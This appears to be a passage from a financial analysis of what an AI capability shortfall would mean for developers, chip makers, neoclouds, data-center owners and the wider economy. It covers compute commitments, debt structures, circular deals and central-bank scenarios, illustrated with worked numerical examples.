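A capability ceiling would eventually remove most of the reason to spend on training. Nobody would know in January 2027 that frontier models had stopped improving, and developers might at first spend more trying to break through. As they gave up, they could move their training chips to serving customers. If inference uses 44% of a developer's compute, as in the 2025 estimate for OpenAI, moving the rest would more than double its serving capacity without any new chips. The chip shortage could then become a surplus quite quickly, unless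 demand had grown as fast.

If models stopped improving, existing chips might stay useful for longer. New generations of models often need more memory or speed than old chips have, and owners would no longer have that reason to replace them, though newer chips would still use less electricity. In McKinsey's example, an owner makes a profit of 8 cents on each dollar of rent if the chips last five years, and would make about 23 cents if they lasted seven. But a 25% fall in rents would turn that 23-cent profit into a small loss, and a surplus of chips could easily bring rents down that much.

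A freeze could even make a developer more profitable. Suppose the company in the table spends $2.5 million a year on research and training before the freeze, leaving a profit of $0.5 million. If it cuts this spending to $0.5 million afterwards, its profit rises to $1.1 million, although its revenue has fallen. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth would still lose money, because a business with falling revenue is worth much less than the one they thought they were buying. If the developer has already signed contracts for the training chips and has no other use for them, it can't make the cut. It would then lose $0.9 million a year, even though more people were using its product than before the freeze.

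## What has been spent and promised on the expectation of better AI

AI developers and data-center owners have signed contracts expecting AI to earn much more revenue than it does today. Whether slower progress would cause losses depends on how much they owe, when they have to pay and whether they can get out of the contracts.

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Forecasters expect their capital expenditure to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). That would come to $4.8 trillion in five years. The Financial Times expects all US spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032 to exceed $10 trillion, according to *10万亿美元AI狂欢成美国隐忧* (环球网, 2026). A chart in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts the AI build-out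 at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railroads at their peak and 1.1% for the internet and telecom boom.

For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of earnings. 环球网 cites an estimate that capital expenditure now takes 93% to 94% of their operating cash flow. Alphabet already spends more cash than it brings in, and its shortfall grew in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft still had cash left over that quarter but raised $25 billion from bonds in the last week of October. That same week, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. These companies can still raise money, but they now depend more on outside investors, who could decline to provide it.

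### Anthropic's commitments and when they fall due

The best public view of a developer's finances comes from the documents Anthropic filed before it went public in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Even at that slower rate, it would more than quadruple in a year.

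Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, most of it an accounting charge. Investors held notes that could convert into Anthropic shares, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that such charges arose because the shares had become more valuable. The operating result, a better measure of the business, went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to expensive short-term computing contracts. These contracts suggest that Anthropic had little spare computing capacity.

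Against this revenue, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments on November 2, mostly for computing. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion and gave a rough schedule, which EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The yearly averages below are based on that schedule and assume that the total for the years to 2030 includes the first 12 months.

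| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments that are not in the total.

How heavy this burden is depends on revenue growth. Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion a year. In the next table, first-year revenue is already higher than that by the stated percentage.

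| Growth per year | When total revenue passes $895 billion | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Share needed for commitments in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | In the third year | $2,584 billion | 17% |
| 40% | In the fifth year | $768 billion | 59% |
| 30% | In the sixth year | $610 billion | 74% |
| None | After about 13 years | $289 billion | 156% |

Anthropic's revenue has to cover staff, sales and other costs as well as these payments. The nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was about 59% of revenue, and left it with a small operating loss. If 59% is roughly the largest share it can afford, revenue has to grow by about 40% a year through 2030. That is a demanding rate for a company of this size, but far below Anthropic's recent pace. At 30% growth, its revenue would nearly triple in four years, but it would still lose a lot of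 money unless it cut other costs.

Anthropic can absorb losses for a while. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue stopped growing, other costs stayed at about $30 billion a year, and Anthropic kept every promise in the schedule, it would run out of money around the end of 2029. Its landlords and lenders would see the trouble coming years earlier and have time to renegotiate.

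### Who can walk away

Some of the commitments in the total can be ended early. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could therefore pay up to $45 billion over the full term, or as little as $3.75 billion from the day it gives notice. SpaceX could also end the deal while Anthropic still needs the computers. Parekh notes that Anthropic can leave a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia runs late.

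Other contracts are much harder to escape. In October, Anthropic reported at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and it must pay much of that even if people use Claude very little, according to an article by Kahn (2026) on the company's share-sale filing. The businesses that buy from Anthropic have made few commitments in return. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, about two months' sales at the third-quarter rate. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

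Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much demand there will be. The company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and could be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. That is more cautious than the size of its commitments suggests, but it still leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome by the company's own estimates, and those estimates could be too optimistic.

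Shareholders need more growth than lenders do. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. Revenue would have to grow about 46% to 55% a year from $68 billion to reach that range. At 40% annual growth, Anthropic could probably pay for its computers but still disappoint its shareholders.

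### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale on June 8, which makes its finances harder to judge. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), but that money came from investors and is not a measure of what customers pay.

Some of OpenAI's obligations also appear in its suppliers' figures. Parekh cites a Financial Times report that SB Energy, a data-center developer, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. SB Energy has not finished any data centers and needs $174 billion of capital to build what it has promised. It belongs mostly to the Japanese investment group SoftBank and also has backing from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

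If "mostly" means more than half, OpenAI has promised this one supplier at least $215 billion, well above what it raised in March. The payments will be spread over many years, and some may never fall due if SB Energy doesn't deliver. The Anthropic calculation can't be repeated for OpenAI without its current revenue and a payment schedule, and neither the amount it raised nor its valuation can replace those figures.

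### How contracts turn slower growth into losses

A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Suppose a developer with $9 billion of revenue this year expects $15 billion next year. It signs a take-or-pay contract for $10 billion of computing and has $3 billion of other costs, so it expects a profit of $2 billion. If revenue comes in at $11 billion, it loses $2 billion, even though revenue grew by 22%. If it had paid only for the computing it used, it would have spent about $7.3 billion on computing and made a profit of $0.7 billion.

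A neocloud has a similar problem when its own leases last longer than its customers' contracts. CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents the computers to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods, according to a New York Times report that Parekh summarizes. The finance professor Schmedders (2026) notes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. If the customers don't renew, CoreWeave has to find new ones at whatever rent the market then offers. NVIDIA, its main supplier, has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032, which moves part of the risk from CoreWeave to NVIDIA.

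Lenders often take the chips themselves as collateral. This works only if the borrower repays faster than the chips lose value. Suppose that chips cost $100 million and the owner borrows $80 million against them, repaying $16 million a year:

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips' value, falling 25% a year | Chips' value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 million | $75 million | $60 million |
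| 2 | $48 million | $56 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $42 million | $22 million |

If chip prices fell at the slower rate, the lender could always recover its money by selling the chips. At the faster rate, it could lose money if the borrower defaulted in any of the three years. Chip prices would probably fall fastest if demand for AI computing was weak, which is also when borrowers are most likely to default. A careful lender therefore gives more weight to the rent contract than to the chips.

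The same rate of decline affects profits through depreciation. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, by the economist Storm (2025), puts the useful life of servers and similar equipment at three to five years. Suppose a company spreads the cost of $90 billion of equipment over six years, charging $15 billion a year against profit. If it decides after three years that the equipment will be worthless in one more, it has to charge the remaining $45 billion in a single year. The company loses no cash from this charge because it has already paid for the equipment, but shareholders learn that earlier profits were too high, and lenders learn that their collateral is worth less.

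### Debt outside the main company's accounts

Meta financed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana through Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. Beignet raised about $27 billion of debt, around 90% of the project's value. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20% and rents the building.

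Schmedders cites an estimate that the project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments, so if that cash fell by about 11%, it would only just cover the payments. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If it does, the data center goes up for sale, and Meta must pay any shortfall between the sale price and an agreed minimum. In a hypothetical case where the minimum is $20 billion and the data center sells for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. This guarantee makes the debt much safer as long as Meta can pay, but Meta would owe the most if it left when few other companies wanted data centers.

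Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for chips. A vehicle borrows about $35 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees about $29 billion of the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, describes a guarantee of the chips' residual value at the end of the lease. Broadcom, which expects to profit from selling the chips, has thus also taken on some of the risk that they become obsolete.

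### Suppliers who pay their own customers

Broadcom also lends Anthropic money for chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt each year instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to $1.54 billion after five years. The loans help Anthropic's cash flow while it grows, but they make a later slowdown more expensive.

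Deals of this kind are common. Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (inter.capital). NVIDIA sells chips to CoreWeave and, according to *I primi scricchiolii dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Lubello, 2026), owns about 11% of it. Storm lists several more deals, including the chip maker AMD's offer to let OpenAI buy 10% of AMD at a penny a share to win it as a customer.

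Critics call such deals circular because the seller's investment comes back to it as sales. For example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. If the customer then fails, the investment is worthless, and the chip maker has in effect given away chips that cost it $4 billion to make.

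The supplier usually funds only part of what its customer has promised to spend with it. Amazon's investment in Anthropic could reach $33 billion, including an earlier $8 billion. That is about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors. Funding that depends on growth is the more serious danger. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a bad year could reduce Anthropic's revenue and the money it can raise at the same time.

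### Why lenders pulled back in autumn 2026

Borrowing became harder in the autumn, while pretraining loss was falling and agents were improving. Companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). A few huge deals can dominate a single month, so the 80% fall probably exaggerates the change. But Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, confirmed that the bank was tightening its lending, and a data-center executive told the Financial Times that it was "much harder today to finance a data centre".

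Axios' Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reported on September 25 that Oracle's debts had revived fears about data-center loans. By mid-October, about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus in New Mexico that will serve OpenAI had fallen to prices that suggest stress. The bond manager Pimco had put about $18 billion into Meta's data-center debt and $10 billion into an Oracle project. Schmedders notes that Pimco had cut both positions by about half by late October.

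CoreWeave had the most trouble. One of its bonds fell below 80% of face value, with a yield above 15%. The New York Times reported that bond prices implied a better than 60% chance of default. Those prices also reflect the extra return investors demand for holding a risky bond, so the figure is not quite a forecast. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational. The company had not missed a payment on its roughly $72 billion of liabilities, and its share price recovered somewhat after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended it.

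Lenders wanted much higher interest from CoreWeave on debt that wasn't backed by customer contracts. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of the company's debt carries interest of around 7%, because customers with top credit ratings have signed contracts that cover the payments. Buyers wanted 15% to 16% on its plain bonds, which finance future data centers without such contracts. McKinsey gives the example of a rented chip that earns 8 cents of profit before interest on each dollar of rent. If the chip were bought entirely with borrowed money, first-year interest would come to 19 cents per dollar of rent at 7% and 41 cents at 15%. At either rate, a neocloud would need higher rents or a good deal of shareholders' money, and at 15% many projects would make no sense.

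Better models did little to reassure lenders, because a lender earns the same interest whether AI is a moderate success or a spectacular one. It cares about whether the borrower can pay on time, and there were several reasons for doubt:

- **Too much debt.** Hyperscalers issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, four times the historical average. Banks don't want too many loans that depend on the same few companies, and large new bond issues pushed down the prices of existing ones. Interest rates were also high.
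- **Delays.** At least 47 large US data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to the data firm RegLayer. Bernstein's analysts considered only about 35% of planned US capacity credible. An unfinished building earns no rent, but interest on its loans keeps adding up.
- **Slow revenue.** The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it in that time. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, said that businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their operations around AI.
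- **Complicated deals.** Semafor's Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes projects that rely on a patchwork of loans, insurance and milestone payments, in which one missed step can cause losses for backers and insurers.

None of these reasons depends on the scaling laws bending. Lenders tightened credit because the money was due before they expected AI to earn it, so claim 3 can hold without claim 1.

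Strong borrowers could still raise money. In the last week of October, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing. Together with Microsoft's bonds, that is almost three times September's total for AI-related debt, though some of the money may not be for AI. Anthropic's record share sale followed three weeks later. Investors had become more selective about borrowers, and companies without large profits or signed contracts suffered.

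### The case that the spending is sound

Gartner's gap between $7 trillion of spending and $3.6 trillion of revenue is smaller than it looks, because equipment bought in 2030 will earn most of its money after 2030. If a company spends the same amount at the start of each of five years on equipment that lasts five years, it has used up only 60% of the equipment's life by the end of the fifth year. On this basis, about $4.2 trillion of the spending would count against revenue through 2030, and less if spending grows each year or goes into buildings, which last longer. But revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest, so a large gap remains.

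Revenue forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In late 2025, Storm predicted that the boom would end fairly soon because customers would not pay enough for AI and cheap Chinese models would force prices down. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, so Storm underestimated demand, at least at Anthropic. Storm's warning about heavy borrowing against chips that age quickly, however, looks more credible after this autumn.

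The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that the difficulty of raising money is "healthy for the durability of the AI boom" because it makes companies choose their projects more carefully and reduces the risk that they build too much. In a note that Ma reports, Yardeni says the build-out is limited by investors' doubts, shortages of electricity and grid capacity, and political opposition, any of which could push share prices down further. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to financing and continue spending, while weaker neoclouds may have to pull back. Oxford Economics adds that a slower build-out would ease inflation and reduce pressure on long-term interest rates, which would make borrowing cheaper.

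The argument is strongest for data centers that nobody has started building. Suppose demand will support 10 new data centers and developers want to build 15. If lenders refuse to fund the weakest 5, the other 10 can find customers for all their computers and repay their loans. If developers build all 15, rents might fall so far that even the good projects fail.

It works less well for projects already under way. A half-built data center can't repay its lenders, and a neocloud whose loan comes due may need a new one even if all its computers are rented out. Lenders can also misjudge which projects are weak, particularly when several depend on the same customer. Yardeni's argument therefore holds only if credit tightens slowly enough for companies with good contracts to finish building and refinance. In the autumn of 2026 the hyperscalers and Anthropic had no trouble raising money, but SB Energy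 had to put its share sale on hold while it still needed to raise $174 billion.

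## Which companies and sectors would lose and which would gain

A capability shortfall would hurt some companies much sooner than others. Rental income from chips already installed depends on how much AI people use, but sales of new chips depend on how fast that use grows. If growth slowed, a chip maker could lose a large part of its business in a year when AI use was still rising.

Suppose customers use 100 units of computing this year and owners replace a fifth of their chips every year. If the owners expect use to grow by 50%, they plan to buy 50 units for growth and 20 to replace old chips.

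| Growth in AI use | Chips for growth | Replacements | Total purchases | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 70 | – |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 40 | −43% |
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | −71% |

Economists call this the accelerator effect. The middle row resembles a moderate capability shortfall, in which agents keep doing the short, checkable jobs they do today but can't take on the week-long expert work that investors paid for. In that case, the owners rent out 20% more computing than the year before but buy 43% fewer chips than they had planned.

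### AI developers and companies that sell agents

The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on work that agents can't yet do, so they would fall as soon as investors stopped expecting agents to do it. Revenue would react more slowly. Programmers would still want coding agents, but customers who had planned to expand their use would hold back, and AI companies would face pressure to cut prices. The European Central Bank thinks competition from cheaper AI models could cause earnings to fall short of investors' expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheaper competitors would catch up more easily if the leading companies' progress slowed.

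Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. Even if all that money arrived in the year starting October 2026, it would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic has committed to pay that year. Most of the rest has to come from customers who can cut their use at short notice, or from Anthropic's savings, which are large after its share sale. The company could also spend less on research. Google's AI business is better protected because its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

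Many agent products come from companies that don't train their own models. They buy tokens from a model developer and sell finished work, such as answers to customer-service requests. These companies would lose sales if agents disappointed, but they would gain if developers had to cut prices. Take a company that charges each customer $1,000 a month and spends $600 of it on tokens. If token prices halved, it would keep $700 per customer instead of $400, and it could lose about 43% of its customers before it was worse off.

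Companies that oversold their agents would struggle more, especially those that charge a fixed price for jobs whose token use is unpredictable. Long chains of reasoning could make some agents too expensive for widespread use, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). A seller that was counting on better models to solve this problem would have to raise its prices or drop the difficult jobs.

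### Chip and memory makers

The Bank of England warns that the whole AI supply chain depends on the investment decisions of five companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025, analysts expected these companies to spend less than $600 billion in 2028. By June 2026, they expected more than $1 trillion. If the forecast returned to its December level, suppliers would lose over 40% of the spending now expected for that year. This could happen without anyone cancelling an existing order, and the suppliers' shares would fall long before 2028.

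Orders would fall later than share prices. Chips are scarce, so suppliers could work through a queue of customers for several quarters. But the queue may be shorter than it looks, because buyers in a shortage sometimes order more than they need and cancel once supply improves.

Prompt payment protects chip makers if a customer later gets into trouble, but NVIDIA has given up some of this protection. It promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, and *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and provide another $105 billion toward an OpenAI data center. If OpenAI's business did badly and it bought fewer chips as a result, NVIDIA's sales and the value of its investment would fall together.

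The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular deals of this kind made since 2023. Landymore reports that they involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Suppliers that count all of that revenue as future sales are relying on customers who will also have debts to repay.

Memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron have more alternatives than the designers of AI processors, because makers of phones and personal computers also buy memory. But those buyers couldn't easily replace lost AI orders at today's prices. South Korea, the home of SK Hynix and Samsung, exported over 80% more in September than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news report *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026). The United States and China account for over 75% of the world's net import demand for AI hardware (Kurtenbach, *IMF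 raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), so if building slowed there, exporters would have few other places to sell.

### Neoclouds and Oracle

A neocloud would keep collecting rent for as long as its contracts lasted and its customers could pay, but its lenders would react much earlier. CoreWeave's bonds were already under pressure this autumn, even though agents were improving quickly. CoreWeave's signed contracts protect it well until they end, but it would then have to compete with other neoclouds for new customers.

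This moment is more dangerous for a neocloud that depends on a few customers. A neocloud might collect $100 million in rent a year, including $60 million from one customer, and pay $75 million for running costs and debt. If that customer leaves and others rent all of its computers for 30% less, the neocloud collects $82 million and survives. If others rent only half of them at that price, it collects $61 million and can't pay its debts unless it saves a lot on electricity. If it instead had ten customers paying $10 million each, it could lose one without replacing it and still collect $90 million.

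Most neoclouds have little other business to fall back on, and one that needed a new loan during a shortfall would compete for it with many similar borrowers. The Bank of England reports that AI companies accounted for 41% of the high-yield bonds, a riskier form of debt, issued in the United States in the first part of 2026, excluding refinancing. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up only 1% of a leading index of such bonds.

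The Bank of England counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, but Oracle's debts make it more like a neocloud than Microsoft or Alphabet is. Those debts include the troubled loans for a campus that will serve OpenAI. Oracle's databases and business software would still bring in money if OpenAI cut back. A shortfall would therefore probably cause large losses for Oracle's shareholders but not threaten the company's survival, as long as it could refinance its debts.

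### Data centers and the electricity they use

Data-center builders depend on new projects, so they would feel a cut in spending within months, while owners with long leases might not lose rent for years. SB Energy is in a difficult position because it has yet to finish a data center and must do so before it can collect rent. 凤凰网 reports that two Australian data-center companies suspended planned share sales in October because markets were volatile, so weak confidence can stop projects before demand falls.

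A data center owner's safety depends mainly on its tenant. In a shortfall, a lease to Microsoft is worth much more than the same lease to a heavily indebted neocloud. The building may also have lost value by the time the lease ends, because its power and cooling systems may not support the latest chips. The Bank of England points out that most AI debt so far has financed buildings and facilities, usually over more than ten years, rather than chips. If AI companies had less reason to buy new chips, older buildings would stay useful for longer, but a surplus of space could still push down rents.

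Finished data centers would keep using electricity even if their owners were losing money. In McKinsey's example, running a chip costs 38 cents for each dollar of rent it earns, so an owner who has already bought the chip would do better to keep it running until rent had fallen by 62%. Even if the owner went bankrupt and someone else took over the chips, the power company would probably keep selling electricity to run them.

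Power companies have more to lose on data centers that don't exist yet. A utility might build 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity for planned data centers that end up using 350, in line with the share of US plans that Bernstein's analysts find credible. If the data centers' contract requires them to pay for at least 80% of that capacity, they still pay for 800 megawatts. Without a minimum, the utility has to find other buyers for the unused 650 megawatts or pass the cost on to its other customers and its shareholders. Power plants last for decades and can serve homes, factories and cars, so even a bad forecast would rarely make them worthless.

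### Why hyperscalers might end up with more cash

Hyperscalers could both lose and gain from the same shortfall. Their cloud businesses would grow more slowly, and their investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies would fall in value. But they could save money by building fewer data centers.

The five largest spenders expect to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026. If that takes about 94% of the cash from their operations, they generate roughly $850 billion and have $50 billion left. If a shortfall reduced that cash by 10% and they halved their investment, they would have about $365 billion left, seven times as much. They could repay debt or buy back shares, and they would need to borrow much less. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to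 Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Reported profits would look worse than cash flow, because companies would still be depreciating equipment they had already bought. If half of the $800 billion went on equipment that lasts five years, depreciation would add $80 billion to each year's costs over that period, however little the companies spent afterwards. A hyperscaler could therefore report falling profits while its cash balance grew.

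Whether shareholders gained would depend on how much growth they had paid for. Suppose a share pays $1 a year, shareholders require a 9% return, and they expect the payment to grow by 5% a year forever. The share is then worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05), or $25. If expected growth falls to 3%, its value drops to about $16.70. But if the company also saves enough on data centers to pay out $1.50 a year, the share is worth $25 again. Companies that could save a lot on data centers would have the best chance of making up for slower growth, provided they paid the savings out to shareholders.

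Hyperscalers couldn't halve their investment overnight because they have half-built sites, leases and supplier contracts. Each would also be reluctant to stop first in case a competitor's next model turned out better. Microsoft is better able than Alphabet to pay for its investments from its own cash flow. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, takes some comfort from how much cash hyperscalers had when the boom began, 凤凰网 reports.

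If the hyperscalers saved $400 billion, chip makers, builders and equipment suppliers would receive that much less, however the saving happened. So the hyperscalers, although they spend the most, would probably suffer less than many of the companies they pay.

### Employers who planned on savings from agents

A company that owns no AI shares can still lose from a capability shortfall. It may have promised its investors lower costs, stopped hiring junior staff, or signed a contract at a price it can meet only if agents do most of the work.

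Suppose a company plans to replace 20 support staff, who each cost $60,000 a year, with agents that cost $300,000 in total. It expects to save $900,000. If the agents can do the work of only eight people, the saving falls to $180,000. If the company has already let all 20 go, recruiting 12 replacements at $15,000 per hire would use up that $180,000 and leave it with fewer experienced employees.

These losses would appear slowly, as managers missed one or two annual budgets. For now, they would be smaller than the losses at AI companies, because few large companies have integrated AI deeply. An employer that introduced agents one job at a time, and kept its staff until the agents could do each job, would lose little.

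### Software, outsourcing and staffing firms

Investors have sold shares in software companies for fear that AI will replace their products. The Bank of England mentions such an episode in the first quarter of 2026, when new AI models led investors to question whether some software businesses could last. Outsourcing firms, which do routine work for other companies, and staffing firms, which supply temporary workers, face a similar threat if agents can do that work. A capability shortfall would ease some of these fears.

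The gain in value could be substantial. Suppose a software company would be worth $2 billion if agents never replaced its product and $0.5 billion if they did. An investor who thought the two outcomes equally likely would value it at $1.25 billion. If disappointing news about agents then lowered the investor's probability of replacement from 50% to 20%, that value would rise by 36%, to $1.7 billion.

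But if the same news sends the whole stock market down by 30%, the company is worth only $1.19 billion, slightly less than before. Software shares would then have lost money, though much less than AI shares. Staffing firms' shares could also fall if disappointment with AI caused a recession, because employers usually hire fewer temporary workers when business is weak. An investor who wanted to profit from a shortfall would do better to bet that these companies would outperform AI shares than to bet that their prices would rise.

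Who gains would also depend on the type of work. If agents fell short on open-ended work, a call center would gain little, because agents can already handle many short, repetitive requests and more employers would learn to use them even if models stopped improving. A firm that designs complicated computer systems or advises managers would benefit, since agents would have failed to master the long, hard-to-check work these jobs require. Some outsourcing firms would gain less because they also plan to use agents to cut their own costs.

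Customers of AI would benefit if a surplus of chips made computing cheaper. Makers of phones and personal computers would also benefit, because they compete with data centers for memory. Strong companies could gain by buying unfinished data centers from failed companies.

The table below combines these effects for a moderate shortfall, in which AI use grows by 20% a year instead of 50%. The sizes are rough judgments of what shareholders would lose or gain compared with what they now expect.

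| Type of company | Direction | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Loss | Large | Valuations fall within days, revenue disappoints over one or two years |
| Sellers of agents | Mixed | Medium | As customers renew, usually within a year |
| Chip and memory makers | Loss | Large | Shares fall within days, orders within a few quarters |
| Neoclouds | Loss | Very large | Credit tightens within weeks, rent falls as contracts end |
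| Oracle | Loss | Medium to large | Credit tightens within weeks, income falls over several years |
| Hyperscalers | Less growth, more cash | Small to medium | Shares fall within days, cash builds up over one or two years |
| Data-center builders | Loss | Large | New projects stop within months |
| Data-center owners with strong tenants | Loss | Small | When leases end |
| Power companies | Loss | Small | Over several years |
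| Employers counting on agents | Loss | Small to medium | In the next one or two budgets |
| Software companies | Gain compared with AI shares | Medium | Shares react within days |
| Outsourcing and staffing firms | Gain compared with AI shares | Small to medium | Shares react within days, revenue over a year or more |

### How much the wider economy could lose

The world economy now depends on AI spending. The IMF expects global growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with AI investment offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, benefit most. According to Kurtenbach, the IMF's forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so a gentle slowdown alone would not make them wrong.

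The IMF and the Bank of England have also estimated the damage from something worse:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | A moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit | Global growth 0.4% lower |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise sharply and the dollar weakens | UK GDP 2.2 percentage points lower |
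| IMF, October 2026 | AI's productivity gains or profits disappoint and investment falls sharply | World GDP 1.1% lower and US GDP 1.8% lower by 2028 |

The first estimate comes from the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), which adds that the effects could be far-reaching if investment in technology fell more sharply. The newest scenario, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), includes such a fall. The table's figures for that scenario come from a brief report in Chinese, 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 reports instead that growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. That would leave world GDP about 1.3% lower, not 1.1%, unless the economy had first done better than expected. The IMF calls the newest case a scenario, not a forecast, and has not said how likely it is.

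The 1.8% loss for the United States is plausible. If spending on AI infrastructure averages about 3.6% of GDP, as the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, halving it would cut spending by 1.8% of GDP. Some of the loss would fall on the Asian countries that make the equipment, but Americans would also spend less because their shares had lost value.

The Bank of England's scenario is harsher on financial markets, with a 45% fall in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. AI companies make up about half of the index. If the rest fell by 20%, AI shares would have to fall by 70% to produce that total. If only AI shares fell, they would have to lose 90%. The scenario therefore implies that either AI shares lose almost all their value or companies that have little to do with AI also lose heavily. Those wider losses could easily wipe out any gain for software companies.

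Britain has few large AI companies, so most of its loss would come through finance. The scenario adds 3.5 percentage points to the credit spread, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments. A company that borrows £100 million would pay another £3.5 million a year. Wider spreads account for about half of the fall in UK GDP, and lower share prices for about 36%. The Bank of England found that UK banks could withstand a shock of this size, but in its analysis the markets for US and UK government debt kept working well. The consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. Investors currently expect AI to raise growth and make government debts easier to bear, so disappointment could push up governments' borrowing costs too.

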